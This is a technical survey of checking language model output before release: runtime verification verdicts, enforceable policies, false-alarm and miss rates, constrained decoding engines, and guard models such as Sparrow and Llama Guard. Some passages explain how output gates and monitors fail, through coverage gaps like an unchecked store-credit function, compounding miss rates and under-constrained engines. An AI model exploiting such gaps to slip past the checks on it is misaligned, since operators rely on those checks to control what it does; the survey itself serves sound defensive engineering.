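# Checking Language Model Output Against Human-Written Requirements Before the Answer Is Returned

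## What a check on unfinished output can decide

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies use these models to answer customers, write code and fill in forms, and they write down requirements, which are conditions the output must satisfy. A requirement might forbid revealing private data, for instance, or specify a format that other software can read. A policy is a document that collects the requirements for one deployment, such as a shop's refund rules. Training and instructions make a model likely to meet its requirements but do not guarantee it, so many deployments add a verifier, a component that tests output against a requirement and returns a verdict. A gate holds the output until the verdict allows it through. If the verdict is bad, the user may receive a fallback, such as a refusal or another model's reply.

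A code verifier is an ordinary program that gives the same verdict for the same input. An LLM verifier is a language model that is given the requirements in its prompt and asked whether an output meets them. A guard model is a language model trained to classify text as permitted or not. Any of these can judge a finished answer, but a verifier that acts earlier has to judge an incomplete one. Computer scientists worked out many of the consequences of judging incomplete output between 2000 and 2011, with ordinary programs in mind.

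### How a reply comes into being

A model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the text so far. The software picks one token, appends it and repeats the step until it picks a token that marks the end. When it has just picked token 40, token 41 and the rest of the sentence do not exist yet.

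Much of the text a language model produces is not for the user. Many models first write a reasoning trace, the text in which they work toward an answer. Some also write tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. Other software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model continues. Everything the model produces before the answer is returned is intermediate output. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and the final answer as one trace, and defines a rule as something that returns true, false or unknown on any unfinished stretch of it.

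A verifier can act at several points. Before the software picks a token, it can remove the tokens that would break a format (constrained decoding). It can also read the text after every token, sentence or reasoning step, inspect a tool call before the function runs, or wait for the complete draft. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes these choices for a reply as a schedule: a reply of T tokens needs T checks if the verifier reads it after every token, one if it reads only at the end, and a number in between if it reads after every sentence. A check on the complete draft has the most text to judge, but it comes too late if the application is streaming, that is, showing the reply while the model is still writing it. Because nobody can recall text from a customer's screen, *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) places the decision before the release of each chunk.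 The stakes are higher with tool calls. The system that Bhat and colleagues built runs its verifiers alongside the model and interrupts only when one finds a violation, but it holds any call that would change something in the world until the verifiers have decided.

### A cancelled order

Suppose a customer has cancelled a $64 order paid for with a gift card and asks for the refund on a credit card. The shop's assistant looks up the order, reasons about what to do, calls the refund function and writes a reply. The shop has four requirements. The reply must be in JSON, a text format of named fields between braces that other programs can read, and its three fields must be the order number, the status and a message to the customer.

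| Requirement | Kind | A violation is certain once | Compliance is certain once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No card number in the reply | Safety | a complete card number appears | the reply ends |
| Valid JSON with three fields | Format | a character appears that no valid reply could have there, or the object closes with a field missing | the reply ends with the object complete |
| The refund amount stated | Task specification | the reply ends without it | the amount appears |
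| Refunds only to the original payment method | Policy | the model completes a refund call with another destination | no further refund call is possible |

A check can sometimes detect a broken format rule at the first letter, as when a reply opens with "Sure" and no later text can correct it. But the check can't confirm that a field is missing until the closing brace.

Card numbers are harder to check. By the time the last digit appears, a streaming application may have shown all the others, so a gate meant to protect the number has to hold back runs of digits until it is clear what they are. Even a run that looks like a complete card number may turn out to be the start of a longer tracking number. Frost gives a simpler example. A pattern for the word "cat" matches a text ending in "cat", but the match disappears if the next letter makes it "cats". Frost's monitor distinguishes these provisional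 matches from stable ones, but it still blocks when a provisional match completes a forbidden combination, because its rule applies to the text so far. This is defensible, but it blocks some text that one more letter would have cleared.

The reverse is true of the refund amount. An unfinished reply can't violate this requirement, because the amount may still appear. But a check can confirm compliance before the reply is finished, although after "$64" it needs one more character to rule out "$640".

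The payment rule differs because the verifier can't check it from the text alone. It needs the order record to see that the customer paid by gift card, and it must finish the check before the refund function runs. A model that tends to accommodate customers may well write a call that sends the money to the credit card. A gate can stop that call after it is written but before it executes, whereas a check on the final reply would come after the money had moved.

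### Three verdicts

Runtime verification is the branch of computer science that checks a running system against a specification. Its standard way to handle incomplete evidence is to add a third verdict to true and false. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) defines the three verdicts by the possible continuations of what the monitor has seen. A property is false if no continuation would satisfy it, true if every continuation would, and inconclusive otherwise. This report uses the terms violated, satisfied and undecided for these verdicts.

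A monitor needs more than two verdicts. With only two, it would have to call the reply that has not yet mentioned $64 either a violation, which would stop every reply at its first token, or compliant, which would be worthless. Under the definition, a verdict is due at the earliest point where every possible continuation would lead to the same verdict. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) prove that the verdict is permanent from then on. They also describe "ugly" observations, after which no further evidence could settle the matter, so the monitor stays undecided permanently.

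That last possibility matters more for servers than for replies. Much of the theory concerns systems that run indefinitely, where a prohibition that is never broken stays undecided forever. For this reason, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split the undecided verdict in two in *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, a short 2007 workshop paper. "Possibly true" fits a reply with no card number so far, and "possibly false" fits one with no refund amount so far. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, replaces the hard verdicts with a probabilistic prediction and a confidence score. A reply does end, however, which settles the three requirements that concern the reply itself.

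A verifier can also reach a verdict sooner if it has information about what the system can do. The monitor in *Predictive Varanus* (2026) considers only the continuations that a model of the system allows. This helps little with a free-form message, because ordinary text generation rules out very little. It helps a great deal when constrained decoding allows only valid JSON, because then no continuation can contain a stray character.

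All these definitions require knowing exactly which continuations comply, but a guard model reading half a reply returns only an estimate. If it labels the first two sentences "safe", the strict verdict is still undecided because the third sentence may contain the card number.

### What stopping can enforce, and what holding back adds

A verdict is only useful if the gate can do something with it. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps a program has taken so far and has a single power, to stop the program before the next step. Three conditions follow from that description:

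- The monitor sees one run, so the policy has to be a condition on single runs. A rule that the shop must treat similar customers alike fails here, because no single reply shows whether it holds.
- The monitor cannot count on the future, so a run that is unacceptable now must stay unacceptable however it continues.
- The monitor must reject after finitely many steps, so every violation has to show at some definite point.

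Policies that meet all three are safety properties in the technical sense, "nothing bad happens". This is broader than the everyday sense of safety, so it covers the refund policy, which is about money, as well as the ban on card numbers. The requirement to state the amount is not a safety property. Valid JSON involves both kinds of requirement: "never write a character that rules out valid JSON" is a safety property, but "finish the object" is not. A monitor that halts the model halfway to enforce the first requirement therefore leaves the object unfinished.

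In Schneider's example, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the service, but it cannot guarantee delivery, because the seller may stop. Likewise, a gate can block a refund to the wrong card, but blocking cannot make the assistant issue the right one. Some safety properties are also unenforceable. If the shop promises an answer within ten seconds, that is a safety property because a breach happens at a definite moment, but a monitor cannot enforce it because time keeps passing after the assistant is halted. Schneider notes that a limit counted in execution steps would be enforceable, because the monitor can stop execution.

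*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) extends the monitor to an edit automaton, which can suppress and insert actions as well as stop the program. The monitor's output must obey the policy (soundness), and a run that already obeyed must keep its meaning (transparency). If the monitor must pass each action of a compliant run before considering the next, and the program may do anything, the enforceable policies are again exactly the safety properties, despite the extra powers. If the monitor may delay actions, it can enforce any property of finite runs by withholding all actions until the withheld sequence complies, then releasing it. In the paper's example, a market customer takes apples and pays for them. The monitor withholds the taking until the customer pays, then lets both actions through together.

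For text, this is the argument for judging complete drafts. A gate that holds the whole reply can enforce the requirement to state the amount, which a monitor that can only stop the output cannot do, but the customer sees nothing while the reply is held. The theorem also relies on Ligatti and colleagues' assumption that an empty run obeys every property. That assumption doesn't hold for the shop's requirement, because a customer who receives nothing has not learned the amount. After the gate blocks a bad reply, the system still has to produce a good one by inserting the missing sentence, asking the model again or sending a fallback.

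Tool calls do not allow the delay, because an assistant that calls a lookup or refund function needs the result before it can continue. Ligatti and colleagues identify interactive programs like this as the usual case in which delaying an action changes the program's meaning. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the theory to agents, which are models that act through tools. A gate that decides before each irreversible call can enforce exactly the safety policies whose acceptable histories its rule language can recognise. These include a daily cap on transfers to one recipient and "send nothing after the user has revoked access", but not "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate cannot reverse a payment that has gone through, and if it blocked the payment beforehand, it would also stop an agent that was going to send the confirmation. Allowing the gate to substitute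 a different call does not enlarge the class of policies it can enforce.

Ray's theorem assumes that the questions a rule depends on are answered correctly. This holds for "Is the total above the cap?", but "Does this email contain personal data?" goes to a judge that can make mistakes, so any guarantee that relies on its answer is statistical.

### Wrong verdicts, and how they add up

A verifier raises a false alarm when it flags compliant output as a violation, and it misses when it fails to flag output that does violate a requirement. The false-alarm rate is a share of compliant outputs, while the miss rate is a share of violating ones. Suppose 10 replies in 1,000 contain a card number, and a verifier has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. It catches 9 of the 10 but also flags about 10 of the other 990, so roughly half of its flags are wrong.

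Most model-based verifiers produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a violation. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Ray shows that for a single decision on fixed information there is a best achievable trade-off, which no combination of judges using the same information can beat. Ray had 23 models score 97 ordinary task instructions and 35 malicious ones. When the threshold was set to keep misses below 10%, Gemma-2-9B, one of the better judges, missed 1% of the malicious instructions and wrongly blocked 78% of the ordinary ones. At a 5% target, the procedure blocked everything for every judge. This reflects the small sample as much as the judges, because half of the 35 malicious instructions is too few for the method to certify a 5% miss rate without blocking everything.

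Neither rate accounts for requirements that no verifier tests. Coverage is the share of people's requirements that at least one verifier tests. If the shop also expects courtesy and no verifier tests for it, four perfect verifiers cover four requirements out of five. A verifier may also test only part of a requirement. Schneider points out that a rule against sending messages works only if its definition of "send" includes every way the system can send one. The shop's payment rule has the same weakness if the verifier checks only the refund function and a separate store-credit function also returns money. If every test case uses the refund function, the miss rate can be low despite this gap.

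False alarms accumulate with the number of checks. Let f be the false-alarm rate of one check. A compliant reply passes one check with probability 1 − f and passes n independent checks with probability (1 − f)^n, so the gate wrongly interrupts it with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n.

For f = 0.1% and n = 100 this is 9.5%, so a verifier that errs once in a thousand verdicts spoils nearly one good reply in ten. A reply of only 25 sentences requires 100 checks if it is tested against four requirements after each sentence.

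Real errors are not independent, and this usually makes the overall false-alarm rate lower than the formula predicts, because errors that fall on the same few conversations or actions affect fewer of them. *FLAME* (Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues, 2025) applied the same formula to a filter for a chat service that gives medical advice. At 1% per message, it predicts a false alarm in 4.9% of five-message conversations, and in nearly 10% if the filter reads both sides. In production, the share of conversations with a false alarm was about 1.8 times the per-message rate, not five or ten times. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found a similar gap on synthetic tool calls, each tested against 23 rules. One classifier had a false-alarm rate of 2.49% per rule and interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions, while the formula predicts 44%. After Beno added examples and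 counterexamples to the rules, the rate per rule fell to 0.83% and the interruptions to 4.8%, against a predicted 17%. Beno's comparison is rough, since the per-rule rates also include verdicts on actions that broke some other rule. The overall rate for n checks is highest when no two errors coincide, and it then equals n times f, which is 10% in the example of 100 checks. The formula is close to this maximum when the total is small.

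Checking unfinished text can also raise f itself. Yu and colleagues counted a false alarm if a guard flagged a harmless reply at any point in the text. On their own test set, Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a guard model for complete replies, raised false alarms on 45% of harmless replies, even though its F1 score on complete replies was 95%. F1 combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are right.

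One remedy for false alarms is to require several unsafe predictions in a row. Most of the experiments in *Predict, Don't React* (2026) count a reply as unsafe only after two consecutive unsafe predictions. If each prediction had a 0.1% chance of error and the errors were independent, both predictions would be wrong in about one pair in a million. But neighbouring predictions are based on almost the same text, so their errors tend to occur together and the real gain is smaller. Operators can also limit the overall false alarm rate in advance. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) set the threshold to keep false alarms within a 5% limit and required 1, 16 or 64 flagged tokens in a row. Requiring longer runs filtered out isolated flags and so allowed a lower threshold, but the first alarm came no earlier because it had to wait for the run to finish.

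The chance of at least one miss grows with the number of forbidden actions in the same way. If an agent proposes ten forbidden actions and the gate has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%.

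## Enforcing format rules during generation (2021–2026)

Software can enforce format rules more strictly than any other kind of requirement, because constrained decoding prevents the model from writing violations. In 2021, this method had an early success with a large pretrained model that generated database queries.

### Rejecting invalid SQL

*PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) added a check to T5 language models trained to turn questions into SQL, the language programs use to query databases. Without the check, 12% of the largest model's queries caused an error when the database ran them.

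The models used beam search, which extends several candidate queries side by side and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, PICARD takes the few most probable next tokens for each candidate, appends each one to the candidate's text and tries to parse the result. If parsing fails, PICARD sets the token's score to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero. According to ServiceNow, which publishes the code, the parser accepts text in fragments. After each valid fragment, it returns a function that continues from that point, so it never rereads the query from the beginning.

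PICARD checks a query's grammar and also compares it with the names of the database's tables and columns. For a test question about the email, cell phone and home phone of each professional, a T5 model wrote "cell_phone" for a column that was really named "cell_number". PICARD rejects that mistake even in a mode that looks only at individual words. Its strictest mode also requires every column in the query to belong to a table listed in the query. The columns come before the tables in SQL, so PICARD can't finish checking them until the model has generated the list of tables.

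With PICARD switched on, the share of unusable queries fell from 12% to 2%. In the remaining failures, beam search ended without finding a valid query. The share of queries that returned the right result rose by less, from 74.4% to 79.3%. The average time per query rose from 2.5 to 3.1 seconds.

Scholak and colleagues also tried running the same checks only when a candidate query was complete. This helped much less, and the gap narrowed only when the search kept many candidates. If the search keeps only a few, all of them may already contain an error by the time the check runs.

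### From a schema to a list of permitted tokens

PICARD tests candidate tokens while the model is generating. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, moved most of that work to before generation starts. Their method, which they released in a software library called Outlines, has four steps:

1. The software compiles the format into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them as characters arrive. For JSON, the format usually comes as a JSON Schema, a document that lists the fields and the type of value each may hold.
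2. For each state, the software works out which tokens in the model's vocabulary the automaton could read from there, and stores the list.
3. After each new token, the automaton moves to a new state. The software looks up that state's list and sets the probability of every other token to zero. This filter is the token mask.
4. The software rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one, and picks a token. The token that ends the text is available only in states where the text is complete.

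If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and m(t) is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for the rest, the new probability is

p(t) · m(t) / Σ p(s) · m(s),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Willard and Louf illustrate this with decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: "A", ".", "42", ".2" and "1". At the start, the mask removes only "A". If the model then produces ".2", the number has its decimal point, so only "42" and "1" remain. If it produces "1", everything except "A" is still possible. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens. Earlier tools tested every one at each step, whereas looking up a stored list takes about the same time regardless of vocabulary size.

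JSON allows objects inside objects to any depth, but a plain automaton has a fixed number of states, so it can't count an unlimited number of open brackets. Engines that support such nesting use a pushdown automaton, which adds a stack to record what is still open. Because the stack can grow without limit, no engine can store a list of valid tokens for every possible stack. *XGrammar* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by separating the tokens whose validity depends on the whole stack from those whose validity doesn't. Inside quoted text, for instance, an ordinary letter is valid whatever surrounds the quotation, but a token that closes both the quotation and an object is valid only if an object is open.

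For the JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, only 1,134 tokens needed checking against the whole stack, and further analysis of the grammar cut that to 120. XGrammar checks the other tokens in advance. Together with smaller optimisations, this reduced the time to produce a mask from 66 milliseconds per token to 0.018. XGrammar also computes the mask on the main processor while the graphics processor computes the next token's probabilities, so the mask adds little delay. In a test with one request at a time, a token took 6.3 milliseconds with XGrammar and 6.2 without.

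Dong and colleagues measured how the mask affected function calls by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The mask raised the share of calls with correct syntax from 62% to 100%. Without it, the model often added explanations around the JSON or put the wrong type of value in a field.

Constraints can also make generation faster. If a schema fixes the order of fields, the only text that can follow a reply's opening brace is the name of the first field. LMSYS's *Fast JSON Decoding for Local LLMs with Compressed Finite State Machine* (2024) describes jump-forward decoding, in which the software fills in such forced text without sampling it from the model. The Guidance engine does the same. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) timed several engines on the same 8-billion-parameter model and a set of function-call schemas. Generation took 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints,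 6.4 with Guidance, and about 30 with either Outlines or the engine built into llama.cpp, a program for running models locally. Outlines also needed 3.5 seconds to compile each schema.

### Which schemas the engines support

Commercial providers soon offered the same technique. OpenAI introduced Structured Outputs in August 2024, and Google and Anthropic have similar modes. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), in all three the developer submits a JSON schema and the provider compiles it into a grammar that restricts which tokens the model can generate. People who run open models get the feature from their serving software. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) lists vLLM and TensorRT-LLM among the programs that include XGrammar.

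The guarantee covers only the parts of a schema that the engine can translate. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 real schemas from function calls, public code and business software, and counted how often each engine accepted a schema and produced valid output. The table shows three of their collections.

| Engine | Function calls: valid output | 10–30 fields: valid output | 100–500 fields: valid output | 100–500 fields: valid output among accepted schemas |
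|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (model alone) | 90% | 65% | 13% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 41% | 69% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 39% | 63% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 28% | 41% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 3% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 9% | 100% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | not reported | not reported |

The open engines all ran on a one-billion-parameter model, while OpenAI and Gemini used their own models, so the comparison is loose. Anything that took longer than 40 seconds to compile or generate counted as a failure, which explains much of Outlines' poor result. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, on which Guidance ranked first. Even so, the differences are large. On simple function calls, constraints improved on the unconstrained model by only a few points. On large schemas, the best engine tripled the share of valid outputs but still failed on most of those schemas.

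OpenAI's cautious design rejected 91% of the large schemas at the outset and produced valid output for all those it accepted. A developer whose schema is rejected finds out before any customer does. XGrammar accepted 69% of the large schemas but produced valid output for well under half of those.

Results on the official JSON Schema test suite show the same choice in more detail. The suite covers 45 categories of features, each with examples of valid and invalid data. An engine is over-constrained if it blocks valid data and under-constrained if it lets invalid data through. These errors correspond to a verifier's false alarms and misses. XGrammar failed to compile schemas in 3 categories and was under-constrained in 38, while Guidance failed to compile schemas in 25 and was under-constrained in 1. An under-constrained engine relies on the model to follow the rules it doesn't enforce, so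 the application still has to validate the finished object and regenerate it if it is invalid.

Engines have improved since then, but large schemas still cause trouble. *ExtractBench* ran 210 document extractions through the structured modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each provider supported only a subset of JSON Schema. For financial filings, whose schema has 369 fields, no output was valid in either the ordinary or the structured mode. *XGrammar-2* (2026) is a newer engine for agents, which may need a different format for each tool call.

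Results also depend on how much of the requirement the grammar covers. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) compared three settings on about a hundred instructions, each with its own schema. A general JSON grammar did better than no constraint, and a grammar built from the specific schema did significantly better still. With only a general JSON grammar, the shop's assistant could return a valid object without an order number.

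### How masking distorts probabilities

A mask checks only the next token, which changes how often the model produces each valid output. Suppose the shop's schema allows two values for the order's status, "refund_pending" and "cancelled". Without the mask, the model begins the value with "refund" 90% of the time and writes "cancelled" the other 10%. After "refund", it continues with "_pending" only 10% of the time. Otherwise it adds "ed", producing "refunded", which the schema does not allow.

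Without constraints, 9% of the values are "refund_pending", 10% are "cancelled" and 81% are invalid. If the shop discarded the invalid replies, "refund_pending" would make up 0.09 / 0.19, or 47%, of the rest. With masking, the shop receives "refund_pending" in 90% of replies, although the unconstrained model was slightly more likely to write "cancelled". At the first step, both "refund" and "cancelled" can lead to a valid value, so the mask removes neither, and the software picks "refund" 90% of the time. At the second step, the mask removes "ed" and leaves only "_pending".

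Let p(t) be the model's probability for token t, and v(t) the probability that the model, continuing freely after t, produces a valid text. The correct probability of t among valid texts is proportional to p(t) · v(t). Masking checks only whether v(t) is above zero, so it gives too much probability to tokens that are likely now but usually lead to invalid text.

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024, aims to sample from the model's own distribution over complete texts, restricted to the valid ones (*The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026). Generating freely and discarding invalid drafts would produce this distribution exactly, but it would take about five attempts per reply in the shop's case, and many more for a schema that the model rarely satisfies. Calculating v(t) directly would require summing over every possible continuation.

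Practical methods therefore approximate it. Park and colleagues' adaptive sampling adjusts token weights using earlier drafts. After one draft that begins with "refund", it records that 90% of the probability after that token leads to invalid text. It then reduces the token's weight from 0.9 to 0.09, which gives the next draft a 47% chance of beginning with "refund". Other methods develop many weighted drafts in parallel, or start from a valid text and revise it repeatedly. All of these methods need more computation than a simple mask, so whether they are worth using depends on how much harm the distortion does in practice.

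### Does a required format harm reasoning?

Tam and colleagues started this dispute in 2024 with *Let Me Speak Freely?*, which tested several models with JSON, XML and YAML formats. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), the results showed that instructions to use a format significantly degraded reasoning, and stricter formats did more damage. Will Kurt, writing for dottxt, the company behind Outlines, published a rebuttal in 2024 that attributed the losses to inadequate prompts, missing context and badly designed schemas.

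Geng and colleagues then reran three of the disputed tasks with Kurt's prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. The output was a JSON object with a reasoning field followed by an answer field. No engine did worse than the unconstrained model, and Guidance did about three points better on each task. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Guidance raised accuracy from 80.1% to 83.8%. But the unconstrained model also had to produce the JSON object, so the test measured only the effect of masking and could not show how asking for the format affects accuracy.

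Lee and colleagues measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. They gave six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, problems in competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic. Each model answered in free text, then with a prompt that asked for a format, then with the same prompt and a mask. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with the request alone and 55.7% with both the request and the mask. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and in 36 of those the effect was already present without the mask.

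These results confirm Tam and colleagues' finding for open models, but they show that most of the loss comes from the prompt. Grammar-aligned decoding can't recover that part of the loss, because it corrects only the mask's distortion. Kurt's explanation also looks incomplete, because adding examples and descriptions of the schema did not close the gap.

The likely cause is that models write less when they have to follow a set format, which leaves them fewer intermediate steps on which to build the answer. In Lee and colleagues' data, 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text answers to the same questions. Formatting was most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the two versions differed greatly in length.

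*CRANE* (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason for this. If a grammar allows only a finite set of outputs and leaves no room for reasoning, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, roughly those that a circuit can solve in a fixed number of layers, however long the input. CRANE therefore lets the model reason freely and applies the grammar only to the parts of the output that need it.

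Two simpler ways of separating reasoning from formatting also worked in Lee and colleagues' tests. In the first, the model answers in free text and a second call converts the answer into the required format. This significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2. In the second, the model writes a reasoning trace before the formatted answer, which improved 43 and worsened 11. The first method roughly doubles the number of tokens. The second adds no cost for the many current models that already write a reasoning trace.

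Newer commercial models may not need either. With reasoning traces switched off, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano did almost as well, and sometimes better, when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok improved on the logic puzzles, apparently because the structure guided them through the steps. These are the smaller or faster models in their makers' ranges, so the result does not depend on model size alone, but three models are too few to show that the problem is gone.

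Masking can still sharply reduce a particular model's accuracy. When Lee and colleagues enforced an XML grammar on GPT-5.4 nano, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a statement that it would solve the problem by algebra. JSON grammars caused no such drop, and the older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same XML grammar. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output covered mainly JSON.

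*Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found a similar drop in a test of whether models could write data correctly. Constrained decoding helped some of the weaker models, and averaged over all models it changed first-attempt accuracy by only two or three points on each task. But Hermes 4 405B, a very large open model, fell from 92.5% to 35.0%. *Capacity, Not Format* reports the opposite pattern for reasoning, where the same format can severely harm weak models and leave strong ones unaffected. The tasks probably explain the difference. Constrained decoding helps a weak model that often writes broken JSON, but having to attend to the format as well hurts a model that can barely solve the problem.

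*The Constraint Tax* (2026) concludes that the behaviour depends on the combination of model, prompt, decoding method, schema and validator. A developer who changes any one of them has to measure accuracy again, because the share of outputs that parse will not reveal a drop in accuracy. Lee and colleagues' masks raised that share from 55.7% to 92.2% while accuracy fell.

### Valid form, wrong content

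Output can follow a format rule and still be wrong, as an example in Willard and Louf's paper shows. They asked GPT-2, an early language model, for the year of Noam Chomsky's birth. Without constraints, it produced a rambling passage about a professor born near Paris in about 1895. When a pattern restricted the answer to a year in the 1900s, it gave 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

Current models make the same kind of error less often. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) gave 21 models a question, a source and a schema, then checked both the structure and each value of the output. Compliance with the schema was nearly perfect, but the best score for exactly correct values was 83.0% for text sources, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) found that masks removed structural failures but left errors of meaning,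 the extent of which depended on model size.

Wrong content is harder to notice when the output is itself a safety rule. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) asked eight language model versions to repair a rule that predicts when an automated driving system will stay in its lane. The original rule did not match the outcome in 27 of 198 simulated drives. The new rule had to follow a grammar of numerical comparisons joined by "and" and "or". The researchers stated this grammar in the prompt instead of enforcing it with a token mask.

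All eight repaired rules matched all 198 drives. Experts then judged whether each condition in the rules had any basis in the system's documented operating conditions and existing rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rule followed the grammar but scored 0.2 out of 1 because the experts rejected four-fifths of its conditions. One version of DeepSeek wrapped its rule in an extra list, which broke the required structure.

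A token mask would have prevented DeepSeek's error but not Claude's. In one typical change, a model replaced the condition that a value be above 0 with one that it be between 0 and 8. Both versions are grammatical, and the second looks more cautious, but nothing in the documentation supported the upper limit. Testing on the 198 drives could not expose such limits either, because the researchers had used the same drives to repair the rule. Gaaloul and colleagues propose a parser that rejects every departure from the grammar, and new simulations designed to make the repaired rule fail.

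## Judging complete drafts against written rules (2022–2026)

A grammar can force the shop's assistant to fill in a message field, but it can't check whether the message insults the customer or gives bad medical advice. Checking meaning requires a verifier that can interpret text, and since 2022 developers have trained language models to do this. The early ones judged complete drafts, and guard models that act on partial text came later.

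### Scoring several drafts

Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, described a family of Google chat models with up to 137 billion parameters. LaMDA writes several candidate replies to each message and then judges them itself. After each candidate, the software appends the name of an attribute, such as "unsafe", and reads off the probability of each possible rating. The model has already processed the conversation and the reply by then, so the judgment costs only a few more tokens. The software discards every candidate whose predicted safety falls below a threshold. It ranks the rest by

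3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and sends the one at the top.

Crowdworkers held 8,000 conversations with LaMDA, some ordinary, some on sensitive topics and some meant to provoke bad replies. Other workers checked each reply against a list of safety objectives, and a reply counted as safe if at least two out of three judged that it met every objective. This method combines all the objectives into a single score, which Thoppilan and colleagues regarded as a key limitation because an operator can't give one objective more weight than another.

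Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, wrote 23 short rules for DeepMind's Sparrow, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening," and tested Sparrow against each one separately. Each rater received one rule, tried to lead the model into breaking it, and recorded whether it had. The team used these records to train a rule model that takes a conversation and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule at any point. They also trained a separate preference model to predict which replies people preferred.

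With reranking switched on, Sparrow drafts eight replies, four without a web search and four using search results. The software sends the reply with the highest score, which is

s · (r₁ · r₂ · … · rₙ)^(1/n).

Here s ranges from 0 to 1, rises with the predicted preference, and equals 0.5 for an average reply. The term rᵢ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule i.

Sparrow's formula can rank a reply that almost certainly breaks a rule above one that is much less likely to break any. An average reply (s = 0.5) with a 99% probability of following each of 23 rules scores 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.495. A better-liked reply (s = 0.65) with a 1% probability of following one rule and a 99% probability of following each of the others scores 0.65 × 0.81, or 0.53. Reranking therefore lets a reply's appeal make up for a broken rule. It also always sends a reply, even if all eight drafts break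 a rule, so Sparrow's score, unlike LaMDA's threshold, is not a gate in the sense used here.

Raters who tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. That figure describes the whole system, because Glaese and colleagues had also used the rule model to train Sparrow. Sparrow broke most rules much less often than the original model did, but this was not true of the rules on stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. The team had collected less data on these rules, partly to protect raters from upsetting material. Sparrow also often found web pages that seemed to support a medical or financial answer.

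Using separate rules made the judging more accurate. Glaese and colleagues trained one classifier that was given each rule as input and another that predicted only whether a conversation broke any rule. They used the same 538 labelled conversations for both, keeping 30% for testing. They compared the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violation above a randomly chosen compliant conversation. The classifier given the rules reached 0.85 and the other 0.77. With half the training data, they reached 0.81 and 0.69.

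A list of rules leaves gaps, though. When raters looked for any harm instead of one named violation, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained harms that no specific harm rule covered. Some harms also can't be seen in a single reply, for the reason Schneider gave about policies on single runs. Sparrow might never state a stereotype and still favour stereotyped answers on average. On Winogender, a test of gender bias, its bias score (0 means no bias) rose from 0.06 to 0.10 after training.

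### From harm categories to a policy in the prompt

LaMDA and Sparrow each had a verifier built for one chat system. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a guard model that other developers could download and use with their own systems. It is a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, trained on a fairly small set of examples labelled with a fixed list of harm categories. The model takes the categories and either a user's request or a model's reply, and returns a classification and a score for the yes-or-no decision, so an operator can set a threshold. It matched or beat existing moderation tools on two public tests.

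Operators can edit Llama Guard's categories in the prompt, with or without examples. Later guards such as *DynaGuard* (2025), OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (2025) and Mistral's Shieldstral (2026) accept a whole policy at run time.

BabelGuard-7B (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *BABELSAFE*), for example, takes a policy, which may be empty, and a text to judge. It returns four lines: whether the text is safe overall, whether it violates the policy, which rules it violates, and a short explanation. Its training examples included texts with one rule, several rules or none, and GPT-5 wrote the explanations. Because the verdict is a word rather than a score, the operator has no threshold to adjust in this set-up.

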